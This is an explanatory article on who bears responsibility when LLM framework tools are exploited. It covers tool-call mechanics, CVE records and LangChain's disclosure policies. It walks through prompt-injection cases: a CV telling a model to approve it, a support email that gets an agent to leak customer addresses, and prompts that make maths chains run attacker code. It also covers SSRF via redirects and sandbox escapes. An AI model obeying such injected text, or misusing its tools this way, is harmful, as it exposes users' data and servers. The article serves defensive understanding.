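# Who is responsible when an LLM framework's tool integration is exploited: framework maintainers or application developers

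## How LLM frameworks run tools and how security flaws are recorded

An LLM framework is a software library or platform that connects a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prompts, data and tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database query, a web request or a shell command. LangChain is a widely used framework for Python and JavaScript, and Langflow offers a visual editor for similar work. The software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, are in the same category. Maintainers, who may be volunteers or companies, publish and update the frameworks. Application developers use them to build and deploy products.

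Sometimes an attacker reaches a tool through the model and uses it to steal data or run commands on the server. Maintainers often say the application developer combined sound components unsafely, while researchers and application developers often say the components themselves were unsafe. They have argued since 2023, largely over entries in public vulnerability databases. The argument is hard to follow without knowing which code runs when a model uses a tool and who wrote that code.

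### One tool call, step by step

A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself, so ordinary software acts on the text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the exchange between an application and a model. A framework automates most of the application's side of that exchange.

1. The developer registers a function with the framework, giving its name, a description in plain English and a schema, which lists the arguments the function takes and their types.
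2. The application sends the user's request to the model together with the list of functions. If the model chooses one, its reply contains the function's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a common text format for data.
3. The framework parses the reply (turns the text into values that a program can use) and finds the function with the matching name.
4. The function runs on the application's side with the application's credentials: its database password, its keys for outside services, its access to files.
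5. The framework sends the result back to the model, which then answers the user or calls another tool.

LangChain's *ToolNode* reference page describes a mechanical process for running tools. The ToolNode component takes the tool calls from the model's last message, runs the matching functions and wraps the results as new messages. It accepts plain Python functions and infers their schemas. If the model supplies invalid arguments, the component by default returns an error message describing the problem.

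"Invalid" here means only that an argument doesn't match the schema. OpenAI recommends always using its strict mode, which makes arguments conform reliably to the schema, but a schema restricts an argument's format, not its purpose. If the schema calls for a string containing a database query, a query that lists today's orders and a query that deletes them both pass. The database doesn't block the deletion either, because both queries come from a login it already accepts.

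### Why the model's arguments count as untrusted input

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it straight into a chat window, or place it in a web page, document or email that the application later feeds to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls the second kind indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

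The title refers to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language of database queries, and in this attack a visitor types part of a query into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as data. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent protection, because a model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one continuous text and predicts what comes next. Training and filtering can make a successful attack less likely. But attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, so a list of banned phrases will not stop them, and it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

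This puts a trust boundary between the model's reply and the function, a point where data passes from a less trusted source to code that acts on it. Anyone whose text reached the prompt may have shaped the arguments, so the function should handle them as untrusted input, like a stranger's entry in a web form. David C writes that, in the worst case, an attacker can use an injection to do whatever they could do with direct access to the tools. The severity therefore depends on the tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

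### A support agent with a database tool

Suppose a shop builds an agent to answer customer emails. An agent is an LLM application that keeps calling tools until it has finished a task. One of this agent's tools runs SQL queries on the shop's database, and another sends the reply. The developer has given the query tool the same database login that the shop's other software uses. An attacker emails about a late parcel and adds a paragraph telling the model to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply. The model calls the query tool with a query on the customer table. The framework parses the call correctly, the arguments match the schema, and the database accepts the login. The framework then returns the addresses to the model, which includes them in its reply to the attacker.

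Every component did what its documentation describes, which is why people can disagree in good faith about whose fault the leak is.

The shop's query tool is realistic. LangChain's *Build a SQL agent*, a tutorial current in November 2026, includes one that passes whatever SQL the model writes straight to the database. The tutorial's standing instructions forbid the model to insert, update or delete anything, but they are text in the same prompt as the attacker's, and the database login still permits those changes. Another tool has a model check each query for mistakes such as faulty joins and mismatched data types, but not for malicious intent. LangChain warns that the tools are for demonstration, not production, and tells developers to narrow the database permissions and add their own validation.

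### Four places where the fault could lie

Responsibility is easiest to assign when the flaw is in the framework's parsing code. If the framework executes part of the model's reply as program code while parsing it, an attacker doesn't need the database tool. This happened in vLLM, a program that serves models and parses their tool calls. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a parser for the Qwen3-Coder model that applied Python's eval(), a function that executes text as code, to tool-call arguments. Any logged-in user who could get the model to place code in an argument could run it on the server. An attacker's ability to run their own commands on someone else's machine is called remote code execution (RCE). *CVE-2026-61539*, from the security company Averlon, lists the same kind of fault in another model server, Xinference. The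 maintainer has to fix the fault by writing a parser that can only produce data, and the developer has to install the new version.

LangChain's 2024 documentation, *Agents*, offered a ready-made SqlToolkit whose tools created and executed queries. If the shop had used it, LangChain's code would have run the model's SQL. A maintainer can make such a tool safer by allowing only reads or by limiting it to tables the developer lists. But the tool exists to run queries that a model has written, and no maintainer can know which rows a particular shop considers private. Much of the dispute is about this kind of ready-made tool. The newer tutorial has developers put the query functions in their own files, so the risky code now belongs to the application, although LangChain drafted it.

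The developer's choice of tool and credentials is a third candidate. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model may use any credential in any way its permissions allow, and suggests read-only logins limited to the tables the agent needs. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends adding limits inside the database itself, because those still apply if an attacker steals the agent's access token. For the shop, a read-only login would prevent deletion but not the leak, which only requires reading data. The shop would do better to replace the general query tool with a function that returns the status of one order, and have the application's code supply the customer's identity from the support ticket. OpenAI similarly advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that are already available to the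 code, though its aim is to reduce the model's work.

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the stranger's access. The developer can also require a person to approve each query before it runs, which LangChain supports, though a shop that wanted automatic replies may not want to pay someone to review the queries. Only the developer can make all of these changes, though the maintainer can make them easier.

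The last stage is deployment, which may be handled by a different team from the one that wrote the application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list exposed endpoints, weak monitoring and misconfigured logging among the typical faults at this stage. The shop might have left the agent's server open to the internet without a login, or run it with administrator rights alongside other systems. Whoever operates the server can put the agent in a container (an isolated environment), restrict its outgoing connections and log its tool calls. David C notes that failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts. These measures limit the damage more than they prevent the attack, and most of them would not have stopped the shop's leak, because the data left through the tool that sends replies.

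A stricter query tool or narrower permissions could have stopped that leak. Both parties could therefore have prevented it, so knowing how the attack worked is not enough to decide who should have acted.

### From private report to public record

People who find a flaw usually report it through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maintainer privately and publishing only after the maintainer has had time to fix it. LangChain and most comparable projects keep their code on GitHub. GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) announced a feature for receiving private reports, which each project can choose to switch on. These reports arrive marked "Needs triage", meaning that the maintainer has yet to decide whether the report describes a real flaw in the project. If the maintainer accepts it, the report becomes a draft security advisory, a notice describing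 the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Some projects take reports elsewhere; LangChain uses a programme on the bug-bounty platform Intigriti.

GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes the remaining steps. The maintainer and the person who found the flaw work on a fix in a private copy of the code. The maintainer can request a CVE, a public identifier and record for one vulnerability in a product. Only organisations designated as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can issue CVEs, each within a stated scope. GitHub is a CNA and usually reviews requests within 72 hours. When the maintainer publishes the advisory, GitHub publishes the CVE, reviews the advisory for its own database and may send alerts through Dependabot, its service for warning projects about vulnerable components.

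A maintainer who thinks the application is at fault will stop this process at triage. The finder may still go public, which GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* accepts if the maintainer does not respond or asks them to wait too long. The finder can also seek a CVE from another CNA, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the best-placed CNA, often the supplier, the first chance to assign one but do not let it block others from doing so.

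### Why the product in the record matters

Vulnerability scanners alert users to flaws by comparing the components in an application with the products and versions listed in vulnerability records. They cannot determine who is at fault. For the vLLM flaw, *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, a copy of the advisory held by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the package (vllm), the first affected version (0.10.0) and the fixed version (0.10.1.1). A scanner can use this information to find affected installations and recommend an upgrade.

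A real case resembles the shop's, but its record is much less useful. In July 2025 MITRE, the US non-profit that helps run the CVE Program, published a record for GmailToolkit, LangChain's component for working with Gmail. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), a crafted email could lead to arbitrary code execution. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The record is tagged "disputed" and includes the supplier's objection that the problem came from user-written code that did not follow LangChain's security practices. The description refers to LangChain, but the vendor, product and version fields all read "n/a".

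Databases then recorded the flaw differently. The GitHub advisory, as copied in GCVE's *GHSA-3G6X-VQ45-V2JV* (2025), lists no affected packages, omits the supplier's objection and has the status "unreviewed". Dependabot users therefore received no alert, because Dependabot doesn't generate alerts for unreviewed advisories, as GitHub's *Global security advisories* explains. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46059* describes a vulnerability in the LangChain project, for which Red Hat has no mitigation that meets its criteria. A user who had seen the flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and in the commercial scanner Black Duck asked on LangChain's forum, in *Security Vulnerability*, for a tentative release date.

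When a record names LangChain as the flawed product, people expect LangChain to ship a fix, and every team that depends on it has a warning to deal with, including teams that never connected it to a mailbox. If LangChain is right about the cause, no release will help them, and the developers who wrote the unsafe code may think they only need to wait for one. If LangChain is wrong, the missing package name has kept Dependabot from alerting its users to a critical flaw. GitHub tells maintainers who plan no fix to say so in the advisory and list steps users can take, but this only works if the maintainer accepts that an advisory is needed.

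The NVD used to fill some of these gaps by adding severity scores and product data to CVE records. Since 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD, has scheduled only priority CVEs for this work. Other CVEs stay listed, but NIST will not automatically add the scores and product data that security teams use to decide what to patch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Nor will it automatically add them to the backlog of older entries. That backlog probably includes the GmailToolkit record, because NVD's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025) still has no NVD assessment. More therefore depends on what the CNA originally wrote.

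If the fault had been in the shop's own choice of login, there would probably be no record of it. The CVE Program's 2024 rules advised against assigning CVEs to products that were never publicly available, which include a shop's in-house agent. Vulnerability databases therefore contain far more about maintainers' mistakes than about those of developers who build private applications on their code.

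## From unsafe library functions to the first LangChain CVEs, up to 2023

Long before LLMs, libraries offered functions that could run system commands, and some applications passed untrusted data to them. Java programmers argued in 2015 about whether the libraries or the applications were to blame, and Python programmers had the same argument over the YAML file format.

### Java deserialization and Commons Collections

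A Java program can save an object as a string of bytes (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). Many server products accepted such bytes over the network. A program that expects a customer order checks the object's type only after Java has rebuilt it, and by then Java has already run code from the classes named in the bytes. An attacker can therefore send different objects, drawn from any library installed alongside the program, and arrange them so that rebuilding them runs a system command. The classes useful for this are called gadgets. Apache Commons Collections, a well-known library of data structures, contained a very useful one called InvokerTransformer, which calls a method chosen at run time.

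Gabriel Lawrence and Chris Frohoff presented the technique in January 2015. That November, Stephen Breen of Foxglove Security published attacks on WebSphere, WebLogic, JBoss, Jenkins and OpenNMS. Eckenfels and Gregory, who maintained the library, wrote in *Apache Commons statement to widespread Java object de-serialisation vulnerability* that nobody had warned the maintainers because the original researchers didn't think the library was at fault. They agreed, writing that the classes "cannot be blamed" and that a hardened library would not protect an application, since attackers had other gadgets to choose from. They announced that they would disable deserialization of InvokerTransformer anyway, because people were asking for it, but predicted a game of whack-a-mole.

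Outsiders disagreed about whose flaw it was. codecentric's *Comment on the so-called security vulnerability in Apache Commons Collections* (2015) attributed it to the applications, while *Apache Commons Collections Java Library Vulnerability* (2015), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, attributed it to the library. The library never received a CVE. Apache Commons rates the problem as high severity on its security page, but refers readers to the CVEs for Oracle's WebLogic (CVE-2015-4852) and Red Hat's JBoss products (CVE-2015-7501).

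Version 3.2.2 of Apache Commons Collections nevertheless blocked deserialization of the unsafe classes unless the user re-enabled it, and version 4.1 removed the option. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, told developers that they still needed to redesign their applications. The current Apache Commons security policy treats deserializing untrusted input as a vulnerability in the application, though the project welcomes contributions that make its classes useless as gadgets.

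### PyYAML's load function

PyYAML is a Python library that reads YAML, a text format used mostly for configuration files. A YAML file could name any Python function, including one that runs system commands, and PyYAML's load function would call it. PyYAML's maintainers write on their wiki that load had been unsafe since the first release in May 2006, and that the documentation had always said so in bold type.

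Vulnerability databases listed the library despite the warning. According to Tenable's *CVE-2017-18342*, load in PyYAML before version 5.1 could execute arbitrary code if used with untrusted data. Version 5.1 gave load a safer default and kept the old behaviour under the name UnsafeLoader. It also printed a warning whenever a program called load without choosing a loader. At least one user asked on GitHub why this new warning was necessary if the default was already safer. The maintainer of a related library, ruamel.yaml, objected to a similar CVE, arguing that load had never been that library's default function.

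PyYAML got a CVE for a danger it had documented and Commons Collections got none, but both sets of maintainers changed the default. The dangerous step in PyYAML happened inside load, so an upgrade made existing applications safer without any work by their developers. Upgrading Commons Collections only removed one gadget, and an attacker could still send objects to the application. A reasonable first test of where a fault lies is whether a new version of the library can make the application safe. In the early LangChain cases, it could for some faults but not for others.

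### A maths helper that ran Python

Early versions of LangChain came with ready-made "chains", each combining a prompt template, a call to a model and some code to process the reply. One of them, LLMMathChain, answered maths questions written in plain English. It prompted the model to write Python code for the calculation, then ran that code with exec, a Python function that runs any Python code it is given.

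*Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, from NVIDIA's red team, explains the mistake. The design relied on a template about maths problems producing only code about maths problems. An attacker could instead tell the model to repeat some code exactly, and the chain would execute whatever came back. There was no trust boundary around the model, although the design seemed to place one there, so a user could in effect run any Python code on the server.

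Someone outside NVIDIA first disclosed this flaw to LangChain in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not promptly mitigated it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April. Its description covers LangChain through version 0.0.131, although the vendor and product fields read "n/a", as they would two years later for GmailToolkit. The severity score of 9.8 is based on an attacker who can reach the component over a network without logging in. That fits a public chatbot built on the chain but not a script on a developer's laptop, so the score depends on an application that LangChain didn't write.

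The first proposed fix replaced exec with eval. Python's eval accepts only a single expression, which stopped some of the attacks in the original report. But a single expression can still call a function that starts a system command, and other developers pointed out that the fix was incomplete. Include Security, a consultancy that later reviewed this history in Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier*, judged the change almost as bad as the initial problem.

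LangChain then stopped using general Python for this chain and passed the model's output to numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. NVIDIA lists its exploit as fixed in version 0.0.141. GitLab's *Langchain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via the evaluate function* describes an attack through numexpr on version 0.0.245, with a patch in 0.0.308. Still, the approach was right in principle, because an expression evaluator gives attackers far less to abuse than a programming language does.

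### PALChain and the SQL chain

PALChain solved word problems in much the same way. The model wrote a short program to find the answer, and the chain ran it with exec. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023), the advisory for CVE-2023-36258, appeared on 3 July. A week later, GitHub automatically alerted a developer whose private project depended on LangChain, and who then wrote *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023). The developer was "not entirely shocked" that a framework able to run model-written code might run untrusted code, but thought that passing a model's output to an unrestricted exec was a very bad idea.

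A proposed fix for PALChain disallowed imports, blocked calls to exec and eval, and limited how long the code could run. The blog's author welcomed it as one layer of defence but noted that it didn't remove the vulnerability. Python code can reach the same function in many ways, and a filter has to block all of them. Attackers later got round a PALChain filter by using names that Python uses for its own internals, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026). The author preferred a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the code can run but can't reach the rest of the server. That is hard to build for standard Python.

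The databases soon held several entries for what was largely one mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) and GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) both concern PALChain's function for maths prompts, and both link to the same two code changes. One entry lists 0.0.236 as the fixed version, while OSV's entry lists 0.0.247. Using CVE counts to measure how careless LangChain was in 2023 would mean counting PALChain about three times.

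SQLDatabaseChain had the model write a database query and then executed it. NVIDIA reported this to LangChain on 20 April 2023, together with a flaw in APIChain that let an attacker redirect the chain's web requests to another address. NVIDIA found both still exploitable in version 0.0.193. The SQL flaw became CVE-2023-32785, and CVE-2023-36189 is a separate entry for SQL injection. Like the shop's query tool, SQLDatabaseChain was built to run queries, so there was no safer substitute like numexpr. The blog's author suggested using a database login with limited permissions and advised developers to treat a public SQL chain as if they had given every user a direct connection to the database.

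### The Python tool and the move to langchain-experimental

CVE-2023-39659 concerns PythonAstREPLTool, which LangChain used in several agents for analysing tables. A developer could call create_csv_agent, or similar functions for the libraries pandas and Spark, to let users ask questions in English about a table. The model wrote Python to find the answer, and the tool ran every line but the last with exec, then evaluated the last line with eval. The code went through a function with "sanitize" in its name, but Include Security found that it only removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from around the code.

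In several GitHub threads, developers discussed better protection, including a restricted version of Python, a small container, and WebAssembly, a format that can run code in isolation. Allowing only pandas commands would not have been enough, because pandas can read and write files. Include Security traced three of these efforts and found that each time the discussion stopped and a bot closed the issue for inactivity, with nothing resolved.

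LangChain instead moved the code. On 21 July 2023, its co-founder Harrison Chase committed a change titled "remove CVEs" (Chase, 2023), which copied the components with CVEs into a separate package, langchain-experimental. He promised "Zero changes to functionality". The old copies stayed in the main package for another week so that developers could switch. In the GitHub discussion of the plan, LangChain said the split would clear the core package of CVEs and let people contribute experimental ideas without others mistaking them for production-ready code. The public announcement, "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental" (LangChain, 2023), described the package as a first attempt to separate uses with security concerns from those without.

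To follow LangChain's migration guide, a developer using PALChain just had to install a second package and change one import line. Developers who only needed SQL written for them could use a different chain that produced a query without running it. Switching chains was a bigger change than the migration, because the application's own code then had to execute the query, which gave its developer a chance to check it first.

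LangChain moved the table agents in a separate change, which it labelled a deprecation. The NVD and the security company Snyk then listed CVE-2023-39659 as fixed, with the NVD giving 0.0.325 as the first fixed version. Include Security ran Snyk's published demonstration against the latest LangChain code, and the attack still worked. The advice to upgrade was fine for a team that had never used these agents, since the package it depended on no longer contained the dangerous code, but a team that used the agents from their new location was still vulnerable to a problem listed as fixed. Consumer Reports, which had been experimenting with the pandas agent to query its product ratings, reassessed its need for a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches.

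Still, the move means fewer people will install the code by accident, because they have to choose a package with "experimental" in its name. LangChain (2025) warns on the package page that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox, and that a component without a security notice is not necessarily safe. But LangChain has since archived the repository, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists it as no longer maintained. A team that still depends on it will probably have to write its own fixes.

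### How common was the problem?

LangChain was the most visible case in 2023, partly because so many people were looking at it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, checked other frameworks with a tool called LLMSmith. LLMSmith starts at functions that execute code, such as exec and eval, and traces their callers back through a framework's source until it reaches a function intended for application developers. The researchers then tested by hand whether an attacker could use each path.

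They found 51 such paths in 11 frameworks, 44 of which could lead to arbitrary code execution. Of the 20 vulnerabilities they counted, 19 allowed RCE and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Maintainers confirmed 17 of the 20, and the findings received 13 CVEs. Five of the vulnerabilities were in LangChain, including three in table agents that share CVE-2023-39659. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports lower figures, 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, from an earlier version of the study.

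By 2023, some maintainers had tried to contain generated code instead of running it with a bare exec, but their methods had drawbacks. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, ran generated Python in a container. LLMSmith found two paths to code execution in Auto-GPT, but Liu and colleagues counted neither as a vulnerability. They thought the container significantly reduced efficiency, and other researchers had already found a way to escape it. PandasAI's maintainers had built their own sandbox, which Liu and colleagues escaped using features of Python itself.

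The team separately tested live applications, which also numbered 51. They found 24 by searching GitHub for projects that called any of six risky framework functions, so they had the source code for these. They found the other 27, whose code they couldn't see, in directories of AI products and on social networks. They broke into 17 of the 51, achieving RCE in 16 and SQL injection in one. In 14 cases an attacker could take control of the server, and in four of those could become its administrator.

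Liu and colleagues already suspected these applications were vulnerable before testing them, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all LLM applications. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and only three of the other 27. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to an attacker's ability to read the code, but the selection must explain some of it, because every application in the first group called a function already known to be dangerous, while nine in the second couldn't run code at all. Attacks rarely failed because of good security. Of the 34 applications that withstood them, 13 were malfunctioning, 10 couldn't execute code, and only two had identifiable protection around code execution. Those two ran the generated code in the visitor's browser rather than on the server.

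Liu and colleagues reported everything they found. Eight of the 11 framework teams replied within a day or two, though their patches often took a long time. Application developers were slower to reply on the whole, and seven reports went unanswered, but some developers put protections in place within two hours. Framework repairs can understandably take longer because a maintainer has to find a fix that doesn't break other people's products, while an application developer can switch off a feature in a single product.

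### Was running code the advertised purpose?

A maintainer's obvious defence in 2023 was that these components existed to run code. A REPL is an interactive programming prompt, so a developer who connects a model to something called PythonAstREPLTool should expect it to run Python. LangChain warned developers in its documentation to use the table agents with caution because model-written Python could be harmful. NVIDIA also noted that the vulnerable chains seemed to be included largely as examples of what LangChain could do.

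But people were using the examples. When Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for their six risky functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, they found 453 repositories. And the defence doesn't work at all for LLMMathChain, which was advertised for arithmetic. Arithmetic requires neither a shell nor access to files, and a developer would have had to read the source to learn that the chain offered both. The numexpr fix is the best evidence of this, because the chain could still do sums after LangChain took general Python away. Running exec was the maintainers' shortcut, and they could reverse it without asking application developers to redesign anything, much as PyYAML's maintainers did with load.

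*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to AI risks for industry and public authorities, uses a very similar maths application to explain RCE. In that example, the web application executes the code the model returns, so there is no framework to blame. Developers who used LLMMathChain hadn't written the step that executes the code and might not have known about it.

The same repair would have made the Python tool useless, because its purpose is to run Python. The maintainers' choice is therefore much easier to defend here, and the developer who put the tool behind a public web page made the riskier one. The maintainers could still have reduced the risk. The Commons Collections maintainers denied that their classes were to blame but changed the default anyway, and LangChain could have supplied a container, as Auto-GPT did. The SQL chain belongs with the Python tool on this test, except that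 developers could take the fairly simple precaution of limiting what the database login was allowed to do. PALChain is closer to the maths helper, because solving a word problem about apples doesn't require access to the server, but nobody had found a reliable way to restrict Python to harmless operations.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for the CSV agent. Its name suggests that it answers questions about a spreadsheet, and a developer could easily add it to a product without considering that it runs Python code. The documentation included a warning, but PyYAML's documentation had carried one in bold type since 2006, and its maintainers eventually decided that a safer default was needed as well.

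## What framework maintainers agree to treat as a flaw, 2023 to 2026

LangChain's maintainers handled its first CVEs one component at a time, rewriting some code and moving the rest into a separate package. They then began to write down which kinds of report they would accept. A maintainer can use these rules to close a report at triage.

### From general advice to a bounty scope

LangChain's security page, which maintainer Eugene Yurtsev added on 16 October 2023, gave developers advice but did not define a vulnerability. *Add security.md* (Yurtsev, 2023) describes three scenarios, in which users ask an agent to delete files, write malicious data to an outside service or drop a database table. In all three, the developer prevents the harm, mainly by narrowing the agent's permissions. The page gave an email address for reports, but researchers had to guess which ones LangChain would consider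 its own problem. The advice has barely changed since, although LangChain now also suggests using a proxy to control outgoing requests.

The rules became more specific in 2024, when LangChain partnered with huntr, a bug-bounty platform run by the security company Protect AI. LangChain's *Updated security policy* offered bounties for flaws in its main packages, but not for anything in langchain-experimental. LangChain warned it would mark reports about that package as "interesting or waste of time" and publish them. Flaws in code whose documentation already carried a security notice would probably not qualify either, though LangChain promised to decide those cases individually.

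The policy also excluded tools. LangChain argued that tools interact with the real world, so developers should understand the implications of their code and "are responsible for the security of their tools". The exclusion covered two directories of ready-made tools that LangChain itself published, though its argument fits functions that developers write themselves better.

Excluding langchain-experimental from the bounty has a similar weakness. LangChain moved the components with CVEs into that package in 2023, which made none of them safer but in effect took them out of the later bounty. There is a decent argument for the exclusion, though, since nobody should expect production quality from a package with that name.

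huntr lists 50 reports about LangChain, dated from January 2024 to July 2025. Ten received CVEs, and the bounties shown add up to $915. Another 15 are labelled "informative", which on bounty platforms generally means worth knowing but not a vulnerability to fix, and ten are labelled "not applicable". The rest are duplicates, spam, pending or withdrawn.

The written scope doesn't obviously explain the difference between some of these outcomes. A report that create_sql_agent could trigger SQL injection was classed as "informative", while a report of prompt injection in GraphCypherQAChain, which has a model write queries for a graph database, received CVE-2024-8309.

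### Two reports of the same weakness

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a web request to an address the attacker chooses. The server can often reach places that outsiders can't, such as an administration page on its own machine or the metadata service that supplies a cloud server's credentials.

The huntr user ehtec reported this weakness in two LangChain components. The first report, on the requests tools, is dated 8 February 2024 and labelled "not applicable". The second, on the Web Research Retriever, is dated 2 May 2024, earned $125 and became CVE-2024-3095.

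The requests tools let a model fetch a web page or send data to a web address. The retriever answers a question by searching the web and reading the first few results. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting langchain package* (2024), which credits Elias Hohl with the discovery, describes how an attacker could exploit the retriever:

1. The attacker sets up a website that appears in the search results for some question.
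2. Someone asks that question, and the retriever opens the site from the victim's server.
3. The site redirects the server to an address on the server's own machine, and the retriever follows the redirect.
4. The person asking can tell the model to print whatever came back.

The retriever can only send GET requests, which normally just read data. Hohl reported that a GET request to an internal service can sometimes make changes too, and that stolen credentials would allow further attacks.

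According to MITRE's *SSRF in Langchain Web Research Retriever in langchain-ai/langchain* (2024), the retriever could reach local addresses because nothing limited its requests to remote internet addresses. The requests tools also lacked this restriction.

huntr's listing doesn't give reasons for its verdicts, but the components' purposes suggest one. A developer who gives a model a tool for sending web requests has more or less agreed to let the model choose the addresses, and LangChain's documentation already called these tools dangerous. A developer who uses the retriever wants search results. It would be easy to add it to a product without realising that a stranger's web page could direct the server to an internal address. This is much like the CSV agent, whose name gave no hint that it ran Python.

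The retriever was also outside the directories that LangChain's bounty excluded. That may have helped the second report, but it can't explain the verdict on the first, because LangChain wrote the exclusion later. More likely, LangChain was writing down a judgement that reviewers were already making.

That judgement changed in June 2025, when huntr issued CVE-2025-2828 after another user reported SSRF in RequestsToolkit, which bundles the requests tools. MITRE's *SSRF Vulnerability in RequestsToolkit in langchain-ai/langchain* (2025) gives it a severity score of 8.4 out of 10, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-70* (2025) gives it 10. The retriever flaw, which had qualified the first time, scored only 4.8, partly because its record describes the attack as requiring physical access to the machine, which makes no sense for an attack through a website.

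So the distinction between the two reports was reasonable but slight. It depended on what a developer could be expected to foresee, and people disagreed about that even when a tool's name made clear that it sends requests.

### Flags that make the developer accept the danger

LangChain added a flag to both components that developers must set before using them. *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* (Yurtsev, 2024) made this change to the requests tools on 7 March 2024, a month after the "not applicable" verdict. The tools now stop with an error unless the developer sets allow_dangerous_requests to True. Yurtsev was not convinced that the flag was needed, and noted in the commit message that the tools were already documented as dangerous.

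The same commit added allow_dangerous_tools, which developers must set to load certain tools by name, including the requests tools and the terminal tool, which runs shell commands. Without it, loading fails. According to the error message, some tools carry a risk that is "not intuitively obvious", such as a web tool that can reach a server on a private network, but every tool carries some risk and developers are responsible for understanding it. Maintainers who know about a risk that isn't obvious are better placed to act than developers who don't, which is a good reason not to rely on developers to understand it.

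A third flag, LangChain's *allow_dangerous_deserialization*, guards against the Python version of the 2015 Java problem. Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle, and anyone who tampers with a pickle file can run code on the machine that loads it. LangChain disables pickle loading by default.

LangChain responded to the retriever CVE with *community[patch]: Force opt-in for WebResearchRetriever (CVE-2024-3095)*, which added the flag *allow_dangerous_requests* and recommended a proxy. The flag's reference page describes its purpose as "to force users to acknowledge the risks of SSRF attacks". Developers are meant to set it once they have taken precautions, such as a proxy that keeps the retriever away from internal addresses.

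The flags help somewhat, because developers must now make a choice before starting one of these components. An older application that used one stops with an error after an upgrade, which alerts someone to the danger. But once a developer sets the flag, the component sends the same requests as before, and LangChain has no way to check for a proxy.

PyYAML's maintainers did more than LangChain's, because their safer default left the load function usable for ordinary files. LangChain's requests tools have no equivalent safe mode. A developer who only wants a model to read public web pages has to let it reach private addresses too, or build the protection themselves, so people will probably set the flag just to make the error go away.

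Vulnerability databases nevertheless treat the flag as a fix. MITRE's record for the requests toolkit lists version 0.0.28 as fixed and links to Yurtsev's commit. A scanner that relies on this record will clear an application whose developer has set the flag and done nothing else. LangChain had also addressed the problem, in its own way, more than a year before the CVE appeared.

The retriever's record has the opposite fault, since it lists every version of the langchain package as affected. The retriever was in langchain-community, and LangChain conceded in its commit message that the initial report named "both the wrong package and the wrong code". Snyk lists langchain 0.2.10 as the fixed version, so two teams running the same code can get different results from different scanners.

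### The rules in force in December 2026

After LangChain stopped using huntr, it asked researchers to report flaws through GitHub and by email. That version of its policy no longer excluded tools as a group. LangChain agreed to address reports about langchain-community, the package that contains RequestsToolkit, but wouldn't pay for them. It still excluded langchain-experimental and example code.

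LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated 9 February, was broader and in one respect vaguer. It covered repositories with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day, and always excluded issues that affect LangChain's users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". This exclusion does little to settle disputes, because the two sides usually disagree about whether LangChain controls the vulnerability. Prompt injection was usually out of scope unless the reporter could show that an attacker could exploit it. For open-source projects, LangChain offered $500 to $2,000 for a high-severity flaw, $2,000 to $4,000 for a critical one, and nothing for lesser flaws.

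By December 2026, reports about the open-source projects went to a programme on Intigriti with much more precise rules. LangChain excludes the following there:

- Flaws that originate in the developer's own code. If the framework runs a developer's code, configuration or integrations as designed, LangChain considers this expected behaviour.
- Prompt injection and unsafe model behaviour, unless the injection is the means of exploiting an actual vulnerability in a framework's code.
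- Flaws that occur only under non-default configurations, whether the developer set up the application insecurely or relaxed a secure default.
- Flaws in deprecated functionality, and flaws in archived repositories.
- Templates, examples, demos and starter projects.
- Flaws in third-party dependencies, or inherited from a project that LangChain copied, unless the reporter can demonstrate an impact through LangChain's code.
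- Leaked credentials with no meaningful impact.
- Any part of a repository that LangChain has marked as out of scope.

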